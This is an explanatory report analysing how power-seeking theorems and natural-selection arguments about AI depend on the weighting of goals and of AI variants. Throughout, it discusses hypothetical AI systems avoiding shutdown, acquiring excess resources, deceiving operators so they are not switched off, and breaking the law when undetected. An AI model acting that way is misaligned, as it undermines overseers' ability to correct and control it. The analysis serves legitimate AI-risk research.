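# Which goals and which AI variants are counted: the distribution assumptions behind power-seeking theorems and selection arguments

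## Two arguments that AI systems will acquire resources

Some researchers who study the risks of advanced AI expect it to gather more money, computing power or influence than its tasks require. Two general arguments support that expectation. The first, called instrumental convergence, comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice. The second applies natural selection to AI systems.

Suppose a company has built a very capable AI system and does not know what goal the system ended up with. Proponents of instrumental convergence treat the goal as a draw from a large space of possible goals, and claim that most goals in that space give a capable system reason to acquire resources. Now suppose a market contains thousands of slightly different AI systems. Proponents of the selection argument claim that systems which acquire resources will spread faster than the others until they are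 the most common kind. This claim does not depend on what a typical goal would give a system reason to do.

Both arguments have conclusions about what is likely or usual, so both depend on how much weight each possibility gets. Critics have attacked the weighting of goals, but whether the weighting of AI systems deserves the same criticism depends on what each argument assumes.

### A goal drawn from a space of goals

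Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means are useful for so many goals that one can predict an agent will pursue them without knowing its final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) lists survival and resource acquisition among these means. An agent can do more for any goal that extends into the future if it continues to exist, and matter and energy are useful for almost any project.

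A modest goal may not limit the resources an agent acquires. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using spare resources to recheck the count as long as it has no better use for them. He says the reasoning is weaker if the agent lacks technology to acquire or convert resources easily, since the effort may not be worthwhile. It is also weaker for a late starter, since rivals may already hold everything within reach.

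The claim that resources would help an agent does not establish that the agent will pursue them. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of an AI system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to stop and hoard resources, because hoarding would delay the milk. The drawbacks of acquiring resources matter as well as the benefits, and what counts as a drawback depends on the goal. Several researchers have tried to state the convergence claim precisely in power-seeking theorems. Thorstad objects, among other things, that these theorems leave out the choices of the people who design AI systems.

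### A population of competing systems

The selection argument needs a population. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ from one another (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents that leave many descendants tend to have offspring that do so too (inheritance). A population evolves while all three hold. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) considers this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of Darwin's theory.

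A firm might run several hundred coding agents, AI systems that write software with little supervision. These agents may vary in how much computing time they request, with some requesting more than their task needs, perhaps because an engineer worded their instructions differently. A *variant* is an AI system that differs from others in some trait, whether because of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its instructions, its memory or the software around it. An *expansionist variant* is disposed to acquire more resources or influence than its assigned task requires.

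When the firm sets up new agents, it reuses the old instructions, so the new agents inherit the habit of requesting extra computing time. The habit is therefore a *heritable difference*. It would not have been heritable if the extra requests had come from one confusing conversation that no later agent reads.

Suppose, finally, that the agents with extra computing time finish more work, so the firm makes more copies of them. This is differential fitness, where a variant's *fitness* is the rate at which people or other systems copy, imitate or build upon it, relative to other variants. These agents could just as easily be less fit than the others, because computing time costs money and a firm trying to cut costs might first drop the agents that use the most.

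Lewontin required a correlation between parent and offspring but did not specify how traits are inherited, and he noted that cultural inheritance would do. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster, because its share of the total keeps growing. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies Lewontin's three conditions to AI and concludes that competition will favour selfish systems.

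AI models already show something like all three. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and traced which ones were built from which. Models from the same family resemble each other more than random pairs do, and families vary widely in size. IBM's Granite 3.1 had eighteen direct offspring on the site, most of them compressed copies, and only two of the eighteen had offspring of their own. However, the resemblance is in metadata and documentation, such as licences, languages and task labels, so these data can't show whether a disposition to gather resources passes from one model to the next.

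Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested the conditions directly on very small models. Each model writes a string of text that serves as its genome. When run as a program, the string trains a new model to write the same string. Errors the model makes in writing the string act as mutations. In one lineage, an error changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment, which doesn't affect how the program runs. All 20 of the mutant's offspring carried the change, so it was heritable.

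In the same experiments, Hintze first let models reproduce in proportion to how quickly they could train an offspring. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent slots in one generation. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. Speed of copying was therefore a poor measure of fitness, and Hintze counts viable offspring instead. For AI products, the corresponding mistake would be to treat a burst of downloads as fitness when nobody goes on to use the model or build on it.

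### Why "most" needs a measure

Bostrom's thesis refers to "a wide range of final goals", which is naturally read as "most goals". But counting cannot establish a claim about most goals, because there are infinitely many possible goals. Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires make the first act more rational, and infinitely many make the second more rational.

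The share of goals that give an AI system reason to acquire resources can depend heavily on how those goals are weighted. Suppose a system's goal is to make some quantity of a chemical, anywhere from 1 gram to 1,000,000 grams, and the laboratory has raw material for 10,000 grams. The system has reason to acquire more material only if its target is above 10,000 grams.

- Give every gram of the range the same weight. Then 99 per cent of the weight lies above 10,000 grams, and most goals favour acquisition.
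- Give every tenfold step the same weight (1 to 10 grams, 10 to 100, and so on to the top). Four of the six steps lie below 10,000 grams, and two thirds of the weight falls on goals that need nothing more.

Both weightings are reasonable. Equal weight per gram suits somebody who knows only the range, while equal weight per tenfold step suits somebody who doesn't know whether the system works at the scale of a test tube or a factory. The goals and the best action for each goal are the same under both weightings, but a different action is best for the majority of goals, measured by weight.

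A *measure* is the rule that supplies such weights. It assigns a size to each group of options, and the sizes of groups that do not overlap add up. The power-seeking theorems represent a goal as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state or outcome, so "most reward functions" has a definite meaning only once a *measure over reward functions* is specified. Counting the items in a finite list is also a measure, one that gives every item equal weight.

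Gallow tries to choose a weighting that favours no outcome. Every outcome has the same expected score, scores are distributed symmetrically around that average, and an agent's score for one outcome gives no information about its scores for the others. Under these conditions, given any two acts, each is equally likely to be the more rational.

Some biases remain when there are more options. In one of Gallow's cases, an agent is offered a series of prizes, one a day, and can take today's prize or wait. With ten prizes whose scores all follow the same distribution, today's prize is the best only one time in ten, so the agent waits nine times in ten. Gallow finds this bias towards keeping choices open, a bias towards the agent preserving its present desires and, with a further assumption about the shape of the distribution, a bias towards leaving less to chance. He finds no general bias towards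 acquiring resources. All of these results depend on how the agent's possible desires are weighted. An agent trained so that it very probably values today's prize most would very probably take it.

### Being possible, being common and spreading

For AI variants, the counterpart of a measure over goals is the *distribution of variation*, which describes which variants a process produces and how often it produces each. The *support* of that distribution is the set of variants that the process produces with a probability above zero. An expansionist variant is in the support whether a training process produces it once in a million runs or every second run.

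The two processes differ in how often they produce expansionist variants, and so in how long one should expect to wait for the first. The rarer process has about one chance in a thousand of producing at least one in a thousand runs, but it almost certainly produces at least one in ten million runs. To argue that some system will eventually turn out this way, one needs only a nonzero probability per run and enough runs. Estimating how many such systems there will be requires much more information, including how often the process produces them.

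A claim about how common expansionist AI systems are must also specify whether it counts versions or running copies. Suppose an assistant has ten versions, of which seven are expansionist, with 100 running copies each, and three are ordinary, with 10,000 copies each. Expansionist versions then make up 70 per cent of the versions but about 2 per cent of the running copies.

A variant can arise without spreading. Suppose an expansionist variant starts as one in a million systems and leaves twice as many successors per generation as its rivals. If its successors faithfully inherit the disposition, the ratio of expansionist to ordinary systems doubles every generation, and the two kinds are about equal in number after 20 generations (2 to the power 20 is a little over a million). If they don't inherit it, the extra successors don't make the trait more common, and each new generation contains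 only the expansionist variants that the process happens to produce afresh, about one in a million. This calculation ignores luck, and a single copy can easily disappear before it has any successors.

Hintze's models show that variants can arise without being able to spread. In a lineage whose genome was almost all working code, 17 of 60 offspring carried mutations, and none of the 17 could reproduce. Hintze then built a deliberately poor copier with a genome that tolerated small changes, and let a population of 100 compete for 16 generations. Copying accuracy rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. All 88 viable models at the end descended from the ancestor through the same two useful mutations, which had arisen early and spread by selection. This is evidence that language models can meet Lewontin's conditions in a laboratory set-up designed for them to do so.

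Exact copying produces no new variants. Hintze infers that a model which replicates by duplicating its weight file cannot evolve. That is right for a single model, but a population that already contains several different models can still change by selection even if every copy is exact, because people may copy one model more than another.

A trait can also become common with little help from selection. Laufer and colleagues found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent (given further training for a narrower purpose) tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. This seems to happen because developers keep making the same changes, such as narrowing a multilingual model to English. Repeated changes like these can spread a trait whether or not models with it leave more descendants. A trait can also spread by chance, which biologists call drift. According to the Stanford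 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry, different rates of reproduction do not by themselves establish selection, since the trait may not have caused them. The two Granite descendants with offspring of their own may have had better features, or their uploaders may just have been better known.

The table matches the parts of the two arguments. This matching is this report's analysis of their structure and does not come from any of the works above. One filter, working out the best action for each goal, leaves the weights on the goals unchanged, whereas the other, selection, changes the shares of the variants as it proceeds. How much this difference matters depends on how the variants arise and what they pass on, so the table does not settle whether the two weightings are equally open to dispute.

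| Part | Instrumental convergence | Selection argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Space of options | Possible goals, represented as reward functions | Possible variants of AI systems |
| Weighting | Measure over reward functions | Distribution of variation |
| Filter | Optimality: which action best serves each goal | Selection: which variants leave more successors that share their traits |
| Conclusion | Most goals, under that measure, favour acquiring resources | Expansionist variants become common |

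## How power-seeking theorems weigh possible goals

A theorem about what most goals favour needs a measure over reward functions, and whoever picks one can be accused of picking it to get the result. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to avoid the choice. They take a reward function, rearrange its rewards in every possible way, and count how many of the rearrangements favour keeping options open. In environments with the right structure, at least as many rearrangements favour keeping options open as favour closing them off, whichever reward function they start from. But counting gives every rearrangement the same weight, and it isn't obvious that real AI systems are equally likely to have each of the corresponding goals.

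### Power as average achievable reward

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, which are simple models of an agent acting over time. At each step the agent is in one of finitely many states and chooses an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. Each state has a reward, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35 per cent of its full value. An optimal policy collects the largest discounted total.

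Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure of it, which they write in capitals, is

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

- s is the state whose power one wants to know.
- D is a probability distribution over reward functions, and R is a reward function drawn from D.
- V_R(s, γ) is the discounted total that an optimal policy for R collects from s onwards.
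- R(s) is the reward of s itself. The agent gets it whatever it does next, so it reflects no control over the future, and the formula subtracts it.
- E takes the average over the reward functions in D, in proportion to their probability.
- (1 − γ) / γ turns a total into an average per step. The discounted weights of all future steps add up to γ / (1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

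In one example, the reward of each state is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there permanently and gets that state's reward, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states settles in the better one, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If the agent can stay in its present state but must return immediately after visiting the other, its POWER approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because it can collect the second state's reward only every other step.

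All of these values depend on D. If D puts all its weight on a reward function that gives 1 for being shut down and 0 for everything else, the shutdown state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues point this out, and it is why they do more than define POWER.

The move that is more likely to be optimal also does not always lead to more POWER. In a small environment from their appendix, again with uniform rewards, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3, yet north-east is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because POWER is an average and so depends on how much the agent stands to gain, while the probability of being optimal depends only on which move is better under each reward function.

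High POWER need not involve control over people either. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that an agent whose goal is to save the whales, or to benefit humanity, will also put itself in a good position to achieve its goal. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

### Counting rearrangements

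The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions obtained by permuting its rewards among the states.

Suppose a warehouse robot must end up in one of four final states: shut down, at the charger, at the loading bay or in the aisle. It can reach any of them in one step and then stays there. Each state has a different reward, say 10, 6, 3 or 1. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign these rewards to the states, so the orbit has 24 members. The robot does best by going to the state with reward 10. That state is shutdown in six of the 24 assignments, one for each ordering of the other three rewards. In the other 18, the best policy avoids shutdown.

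Swapping rewards gives the same result without listing every arrangement. Shutdown is best in six arrangements. Exchanging the rewards of shutdown and the charger in each of these gives six new arrangements, all different, in which the charger is best. Exchanging shutdown's reward with the loading bay's gives another six, and with the aisle's, six more. So for every arrangement in which shutdown is best, there are three in which avoiding it is best. This holds whatever the rewards are, as long as they differ.

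Turner and colleagues prove a general version. They compare two actions, a and b, by the futures that each leaves open. Suppose that, after one exchanges certain pairs of states, every future available after b becomes a future available after a. They then say that the futures after a contain a copy of the futures after b. The same exchange turns any reward function that makes b better into one that makes a better, and it never turns two different functions into the same one. In every orbit, therefore, the reward functions that favour a are at least as numerous as those that favour b. (There is a side condition: the agent must not be able to reach the states in question by some third action.)

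In the theorems, "most" refers to a count over an orbit, the set of versions of a reward function produced by permuting the states. The definition also covers distributions over reward functions, since their states can be permuted in the same way. If the rewards of all states are independent draws from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so its orbit has one member. The result about counts is then also a result about probabilities under that distribution. If a distribution treats states differently, the theorem compares it with its permuted versions but does not establish which of them describes a given AI system.

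Now keep the robot and its 24 arrangements, and put 90 per cent of the weight on the six that favour shutdown.

| Best final state | Number of arrangements | Share with equal weights | Share with 90% on shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shutdown | 6 | 25% | 90% |
| Charger | 6 | 25% | 3.3% |
| Loading bay | 6 | 25% | 3.3% |
| Aisle | 6 | 25% | 3.3% |

Eighteen of the 24 arrangements still favour avoiding shutdown, but they now carry only 10 per cent of the weight. The theorem still holds, because it concerns only the number of arrangements. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their use of "most" implies a counting measure on each orbit, and that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others in practice.

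We can at least use the count to work out how uneven the weights must be to reverse the result. Here an arrangement that favours shutdown must on average carry more than three times the weight of one that doesn't. With 1,000 final states, of which one is shutdown, it must carry more than 999 times the weight. This is less demanding than it sounds, because it only requires more than half of the total weight to lie on goals that favour shutdown. A training process that reliably taught systems to shut down when told to would meet that requirement.

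Shutdown isn't special in the robot's case. Eighteen of the 24 arrangements also favour avoiding the charger, and if one compares shutdown with the charger alone, each beats the other in 12. What the count favours is the larger group of final states over the smaller one. Shutdown matters in realistic environments because an agent that enters it can't go on to anything else, whereas an agent that passes the charger can. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, a video game, at a moment when a ghost is about to kill the player on the left. Going left leads to a single "game over" state, and going elsewhere leaves thousands of possible endings open, so most reward functions favour not going left. (This version of the result is for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. The versions that hold at every discount rate require symmetries that are hard to satisfy.)

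The count also depends on what one treats as a separate state. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states which the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it over the alternatives. For the warehouse robot, one could replace shutdown with ten states in which the robot is just as inactive and which differ only in the number of sheep it has counted. With 13 final states, the highest reward falls on an inactive one in 10/13 of the arrangements, or 77 per cent, up from 25 per cent with a single shutdown state.

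Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem with a dilemma. They may accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then there is an easy way to make those agents harmless. Or they may say that a sophisticated agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, but then they can no longer count reward functions that value those states very differently. The second answer is surely better, but it replaces equal counting with a judgement about which states an agent would value alike, and someone then has to defend that judgement for every other group of states too.

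The proofs concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, not acquiring resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies for far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that the argument for an AI catastrophe needs this further claim, and that resistance to shutdown mostly matters once a system has a goal that people would want to stop it from pursuing.

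### Retargetable decision procedures

Real AI systems rarely find optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) therefore drops the optimality requirement. It covers any procedure that takes a parameter as input and returns a probability for each group of outcomes. The parameter may be a reward function or any other setting that affects the decision.

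Such a procedure is *retargetable* from one group of outcomes, A, to another, B, if one can permute the parameters that lead it to A so that they lead it to B instead. In the simplest case, a single permutation works for every parameter that favours A. By the swapping argument, each orbit then contains at least as many parameters that favour B as favour A.

The stronger theorem uses n permutations and has three conditions. Each permutation must turn any parameter that favours A into one that favours B. The permuted parameters must belong to the set of parameters under consideration. No two permutations may produce the same parameter, even from different starting parameters, because it would then be counted twice. If these conditions hold, at least n times as many parameters in every orbit favour B as favour A, where n is 3 for the warehouse robot.

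Several procedures besides reward maximisation qualify. One picks a final state at random, so it usually lands in the larger group. Another tries out actions, estimates their rewards and chooses the action that seems best. A procedure that always makes the same choice does not qualify, because changing its parameters never changes that choice.

The main illustration is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys, swords and other items. Turner and Tadepalli imagine training an agent with a reward for each kind of item it holds at the end. DQN, an older learning algorithm, explores so poorly that no such reward can retarget it to rooms beyond the first. A better algorithm may learn to stay for the nearby key when keys are worth more than swords, and to leave and fetch a sword when the two values are swapped. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that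 algorithms generally become more retargetable as they become more capable, because useful training methods are ones that people can direct to many different tasks.

This improves on the earlier theorem, which applied only to agents that behave perfectly, but it leaves open how to weight the possible goals. The simplest definition requires the set of parameters to be *closed under permutation*, which means that if it contains a reward function, it also contains every rearrangement of that function. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge in a footnote that they are "not yet worrying about" which inputs are plausible when they use this definition. The assumption looks far-fetched for real designers, because an engineer who might reward a robot for delivering parcels undamaged would be less likely to reward it for crushing them.

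The stronger theorem allows a restricted set of reward functions, but the restriction can then decide the result. Suppose the warehouse robot's engineers would only ever write one of the six reward functions that make shutdown best. The count is then 6 to 0 in favour of shutdown. If they might also write one of the six that make the charger best, the count is 6 to 6. The count returns to 18 against 6 only if the engineers might write any of the 24 functions, and it can be read as a probability only if they are equally likely to write each one.

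The choice of which parameters to permute also matters. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, assigning a separate reward to every possible screen gives an astronomically large orbit, while assigning one value to each of the four kinds of item allows at most 24 rearrangements. A result that holds for most rewards over screens may not hold for most values for items.

The goal a system learns can also differ from the reward its designers set. Turner and Tadepalli warn that training on a reward does not necessarily produce a system that tries to maximise it. They think different rewards would still instil different goals in advanced systems, but call this speculation. If they are right, forecasters need the distribution of learned goals, which may be quite different from the distribution of rewards that designers write.

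### The people who choose the goal

Turner and colleagues write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under the conditions of their theorem. They add that we do have prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that avoids bad power-seeking.

In the 2024 paper on power-seeking theorems, Thorstad objects to this and calls the problem *designer neutrality*. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build AI systems, so they show at most what would happen if those people exercised no judgement. Choosing a suitable reward function may be difficult, but Thorstad says the difficulty "must be argued for, not assumed".

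The 2026 paper makes a related point without using the label. Thorstad imagines valuing helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A permutation swaps these values, but it does not follow that a person with different parents and a different upbringing could easily have ended up with the swapped values. The counting argument does even worse if blackmail and murder are added to the list, because this greatly increases the number of permutations on which some crime is best but hardly changes the chance that the person becomes a criminal.

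The example works because we already know a good deal about how people acquire values. It shows that the number of bad outcomes is a poor guide to their probability when learning shapes the values, but not that AI training shapes values as dependably as an upbringing does. Thorstad expects that a superintelligent system, even with imperfect moral learning and imperfect data, would reliably judge shutting itself down to be better than disempowering humanity. That is a claim about which goals training makes likely, and it needs evidence as much as the opposite claim does. Selection arguments also depend on how much control designers have, since people choose which AI variants to build.

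### Random desires

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are drawn at random, and asks what would follow. An AI system trained for a task might be more likely to want to perform that task than to want anything else, which Gallow calls a fair concern but sets aside. The biases that follow from random desires, such as a bias towards keeping choices open, are weaker and stranger than the usual warnings suggest.

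One bias favours acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the agent's scores for outcomes follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected score of an act that is certain to produce one outcome has the same standard deviation. If an act is equally likely to produce either of two outcomes, its expected score is the average of their scores, which has a standard deviation of about 0.71σ. The more certain act is therefore more likely to have an extreme score, good or bad, which makes it more likely to be the best when there are three or more acts to choose from. The effect can be modest. In an illustration with three acts, Gallow puts their chances of being chosen at 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

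The bias towards keeping choices open can lead an agent to risk its own survival. In Gallow's example, an agent chooses between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Nearly all possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent that chooses a plan based on random desires will probably play.

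Gallow's even odds between any two acts are consistent with the theorems. In the robot example, shutdown and the charger each beat the other in 12 of the 24 arrangements, but shutdown loses to at least one of the other three states in 18. Similarly, if 100 plans have scores drawn independently from one distribution, and 90 of them begin with buying more computing power, each plan in any pair is equally likely to score higher, but the best of the 100 has a 90% chance of beginning with the purchase.

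Whether acquiring resources is usually worthwhile therefore depends on how many of the available plans include it, which varies from one decision to another. Gallow knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to all the decisions an agent might face. So a claim that AI systems will probably seek resources requires weighting situations as well as goals.

In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow invited critics of the random draw to say which probability distribution they would use instead. Gallow had used the draw to try to be charitable to people who hold that an intelligent system could have any goal. The challenge is reasonable, because any claim that AI systems are likely or unlikely to seek power relies on some distribution of goals.

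### More weight for simple goals

One possible answer is a *simplicity prior*, which gives simple goals more weight than complicated ones. A reward function's weight halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. Part of the swapping argument still holds under this unequal weighting.

Suppose a reward function makes shutdown best for the warehouse robot. Adding an instruction to its program, such as "exchange the rewards of shutdown and the charger", gives a program for a rearranged function. If that instruction takes five bits, the rearranged function has at least 1/32 of the original's weight. Three such functions, each made with a different five-bit exchange, together have at least 3/32 of the original's weight. The three functions that favour avoiding shutdown therefore have at least 3/35, or about 9 per cent, of the weight on all four.

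So a simplicity prior can't make the avoidance of shutdown vanishingly rare as long as the exchange is easy to describe, but the guaranteed share is only 9 per cent, far short of a majority. Adding final states doesn't raise the guarantee, because the instruction must then specify which of many exchanges to make. With 1,024 alternatives, that takes about ten more bits, which cuts the weight of each rearranged function by a factor of about 1,024 and cancels the gain from having more of them. The true share may be far higher than the guarantee, since a goal that favours the charger may be just as short as one that favours shutdown, but it can't be worked out from the exchanges alone.

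A simplicity prior also requires a choice of programming language. If the language has a symbol for "shut down", a reward for shutting down has a very short program and gets much more weight than it would if the program had to describe the robot's circuits. Someone using the prior would also have to show that training produces goals in roughly these proportions. Measurements showing that neural networks are biased toward simple functions would not by themselves settle which goals are simple.

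### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the theorem to account for training. They assume that the agent learns a goal from the training-compatible goal set, which contains the goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that when the agent faces a new situation where it can shut down or avoid shutdown, it is likely to avoid shutdown.

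Training may not remove the problem, as the warehouse robot shows. Suppose the robot has learned to carry parcels in one building, and training fixed the reward of every state there. Engineers then move it to a second building, which has four final states that never came up in the first. Many goals that assign the same rewards in the first building assign different ones in the second. If the rewards of the four new states can be rearranged freely, there are again 24 arrangements for each way of setting the remaining rewards, and 18 of them favour avoiding shutdown.

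This partly answers the charge of designer neutrality, because the designers' choice of training rewards now rules out many goals, but it doesn't determine how to weight the goals that remain. Counting those goals equally would be appropriate if what the robot learned in the first building had no effect on how it values the states in the second. If it learned to stop whenever an operator says so, and still does this in the second building, the six arrangements that favour shutdown may have most of the weight. Thorstad also notes that this theorem, like those it extends, is about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, and does not establish that an agent will pursue power as such.

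Goals that fit training equally well can lead to different behavior later. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which an agent trained to open chests with keys also acquired the goal of collecting keys, and in a setting full of keys it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such failures occur in very simple systems and become less likely as systems learn from a wider range of situations. The evidence Thorstad offers for this is weak. GPT-4o, which was already far from the best language model available, explained in conversation that collecting keys without opening chests would be a mistake. But a system can give the right answer about a game and still act on some other goal when it plays. The disagreement is about how often training produces each of the goals that fit it equally well, and neither counting permutations nor questioning a chatbot measures that.

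## What selection arguments assume about differences among AI systems

A selection argument may seem not to depend on how often training produces each goal. If AI systems that acquire resources outcompete the rest, they should spread whether training produces one in every ten runs or one in every ten thousand. Hendrycks presents this as an advantage over earlier accounts of AI risk, which he says often relied on flaws in training or random failures, "fragile mechanisms instead of robust processes". He says natural selection will operate on AI systems as long as Lewontin's three conditions hold.

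Those conditions establish only that selection will change a population. They would also hold if the most frugal systems spread fastest. The conclusion that AI systems will become expansionist requires further premises about which systems arise and what makes them spread.

### The argument in premises

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. With Lewontin's conditions filled in, the argument runs as follows:

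1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ from one another.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers (or other AI systems) copy, modify or imitate them.
3. Some agents will spread faster than others.
4. Selfish agents will tend to spread faster than unselfish ones.
5. Competition will be strong enough that safety measures do not reverse this tendency.
6. Therefore, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

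"Selfish" here describes behaviour that helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. An AI system that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless can count as selfish. Selfish agents therefore spread faster almost by definition, but it doesn't follow that the agents which spread fastest will be expansionist. Hendrycks himself points out in an appendix that an agent which hoards power may do worse than one which gives some up to create other agents like itself. He also thinks that an AI system obsessed with making paperclips would fare badly among rivals without such an obsession.

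### The case for variation

In the section on variation, Hendrycks expects many useful AI systems to develop side by side, as they do now, rather than a single system becoming all-powerful almost overnight. He gives three reasons why variety is useful. A varied population copes better with shocks, just as a farmer who plants several kinds of seed is less likely to lose the whole field to one disease. Agents can specialise to meet the different needs of individuals, armies and corporations. A group that combines varied judgements also tends to be more accurate than a single expert.

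This is plausible, and the models Laufer and colleagues examined leave little doubt that AI systems differ. But we can't tell from these reasons how many agents will be expansionist. Systems that pool their judgements need to make different mistakes, but they can do that while all requesting the same amount of computing time. A hospital's agents and a warehouse's agents may have no skills in common and still be equally restrained. Hendrycks says agents could differ in their goals, but he doesn't give even a rough distribution of those goals. Fisher's theorem, which he cites in the same section, relates the speed of adaptation to the amount of variation, and so takes that amount as given.

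### From "don't break the law" to "don't get caught"

In a more specific fictional scenario earlier in the paper, companies give their agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and side-constraints, which limit how an agent may pursue its goal. Some companies write "don't break the law", while less responsible ones write "don't get caught breaking the law". Hendrycks expects agents with the weaker constraint to generally do better because they have more options. Such an agent may seldom break the law, but it has an advantage whenever it can do so unnoticed.

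Suppose 100 firms run AI agents that place advertisements, and one firm uses the weaker instruction. These agents vary, as the argument requires. But they would also vary if they differed only in how politely they wrote, or if all had to obey the law and some also had to consult a lawyer. Selection among those agents could not make law-breaking common, because none of them is willing to break the law. The weaker instruction can take over only if four conditions hold, which the paper does not list separately.

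Selection can favor agents with the weaker constraint only if some arise. That is easy here, since somebody only has to type a sentence. It is harder for a disposition nobody would ask for, such as deceiving the agent's own operators. Hendrycks says most AI systems may at first be unable to deceive people in order to stay switched on, but people will be less likely to switch off the few that can, so deception will become more common. The obvious source of those few is an unintended effect of training. For traits like this one, the selection argument relies on the same kind of accident as the accounts he considers fragile.

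These differences must also arise often enough. If only one firm tries the weaker instruction, it may go bankrupt, or replace its agent for an unrelated reason, before anybody imitates it, and a law-abiding agent that writes better advertisements may take over the market. If a few firms try the weaker instruction every year, the instruction has many more chances to spread. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) also notes that selection without a source of new variants makes a population more uniform over time.

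The difference has to be heritable. Rival firms that notice the agent's success may buy the same model and write their own instructions, including "don't break the law". Their agents would then resemble the successful one in nearly everything except its weaker constraint against breaking the law. Hendrycks treats inheritance as easy to establish, because any similarity between successive systems counts, and even systems trained from scratch reuse earlier architectures and datasets. Such similarities allow selection to act on some traits, but they don't show that an agent's successors will inherit the weaker constraint.

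His appendix gives a stricter version of the conditions, taken from Godfrey-Smith, that applies to one trait at a time. Agents must vary in that trait, the trait must help cause differences in how much information they leave behind, and the variation must persist "without developmental bias". Roughly, this means that nothing in how new agents are made systematically pushes the trait in one direction. This last condition would fail if every developer trained each new agent to restore its respect for the law.

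Finally, the trait must not come with faults that cancel its advantage. An agent that hides things from regulators might also hide failed campaigns from the firm that runs it, which might lead the firm to get rid of it. Or perhaps the only firms that would write "don't get caught" are also careless in other ways, so their agents are worse at advertising. In either case, the agents with the extra option would lose despite its value.

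A harmful trait can also spread without any advantage of its own if it comes with traits that developers want. Hendrycks contrasts Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 using explicit rules that people could inspect, with AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and is much harder to understand. Developers moved to learning systems because they were more versatile and performed better, and opacity came with those advantages. To predict which traits will spread, one has to know which combinations of traits developers produce.

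### One less careful developer among many

Hendrycks claims that even if some developers build altruistic AI systems, others will build less altruistic ones, which will win. This argument seems not to depend on how often developers build less altruistic systems, because with enough developers, surely at least one will.

That is an argument about support, and it works well if developers are independent of one another. If each of 100 developers has a 5 per cent chance of building such a system, the chance that at least one does is above 99 per cent. But many developers start from the same few models and use similar safety methods, so they will tend to succeed or fail together, and 100 developers may provide far fewer than 100 independent chances.

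"Less altruistic" is also only a relative term. Suppose the most altruistic agents on the market refuse any task that poses a risk to the public, and the least altruistic accept tasks that pose a very small risk. If the least altruistic agents outcompete the rest, the agents left on the market are still fairly altruistic. For selection to produce agents that are indifferent to people, developers must keep introducing agents less altruistic than any already on the market, and these must keep outcompeting the ones before them.

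If a less careful developer's model is a year behind the best ones, the gain from weaker constraints has to make up for that year. The claim that less altruistic agents will outcompete the others therefore assumes either that the agents are otherwise about equally capable or that the advantage of being less altruistic is large enough to outweigh the differences in capability.

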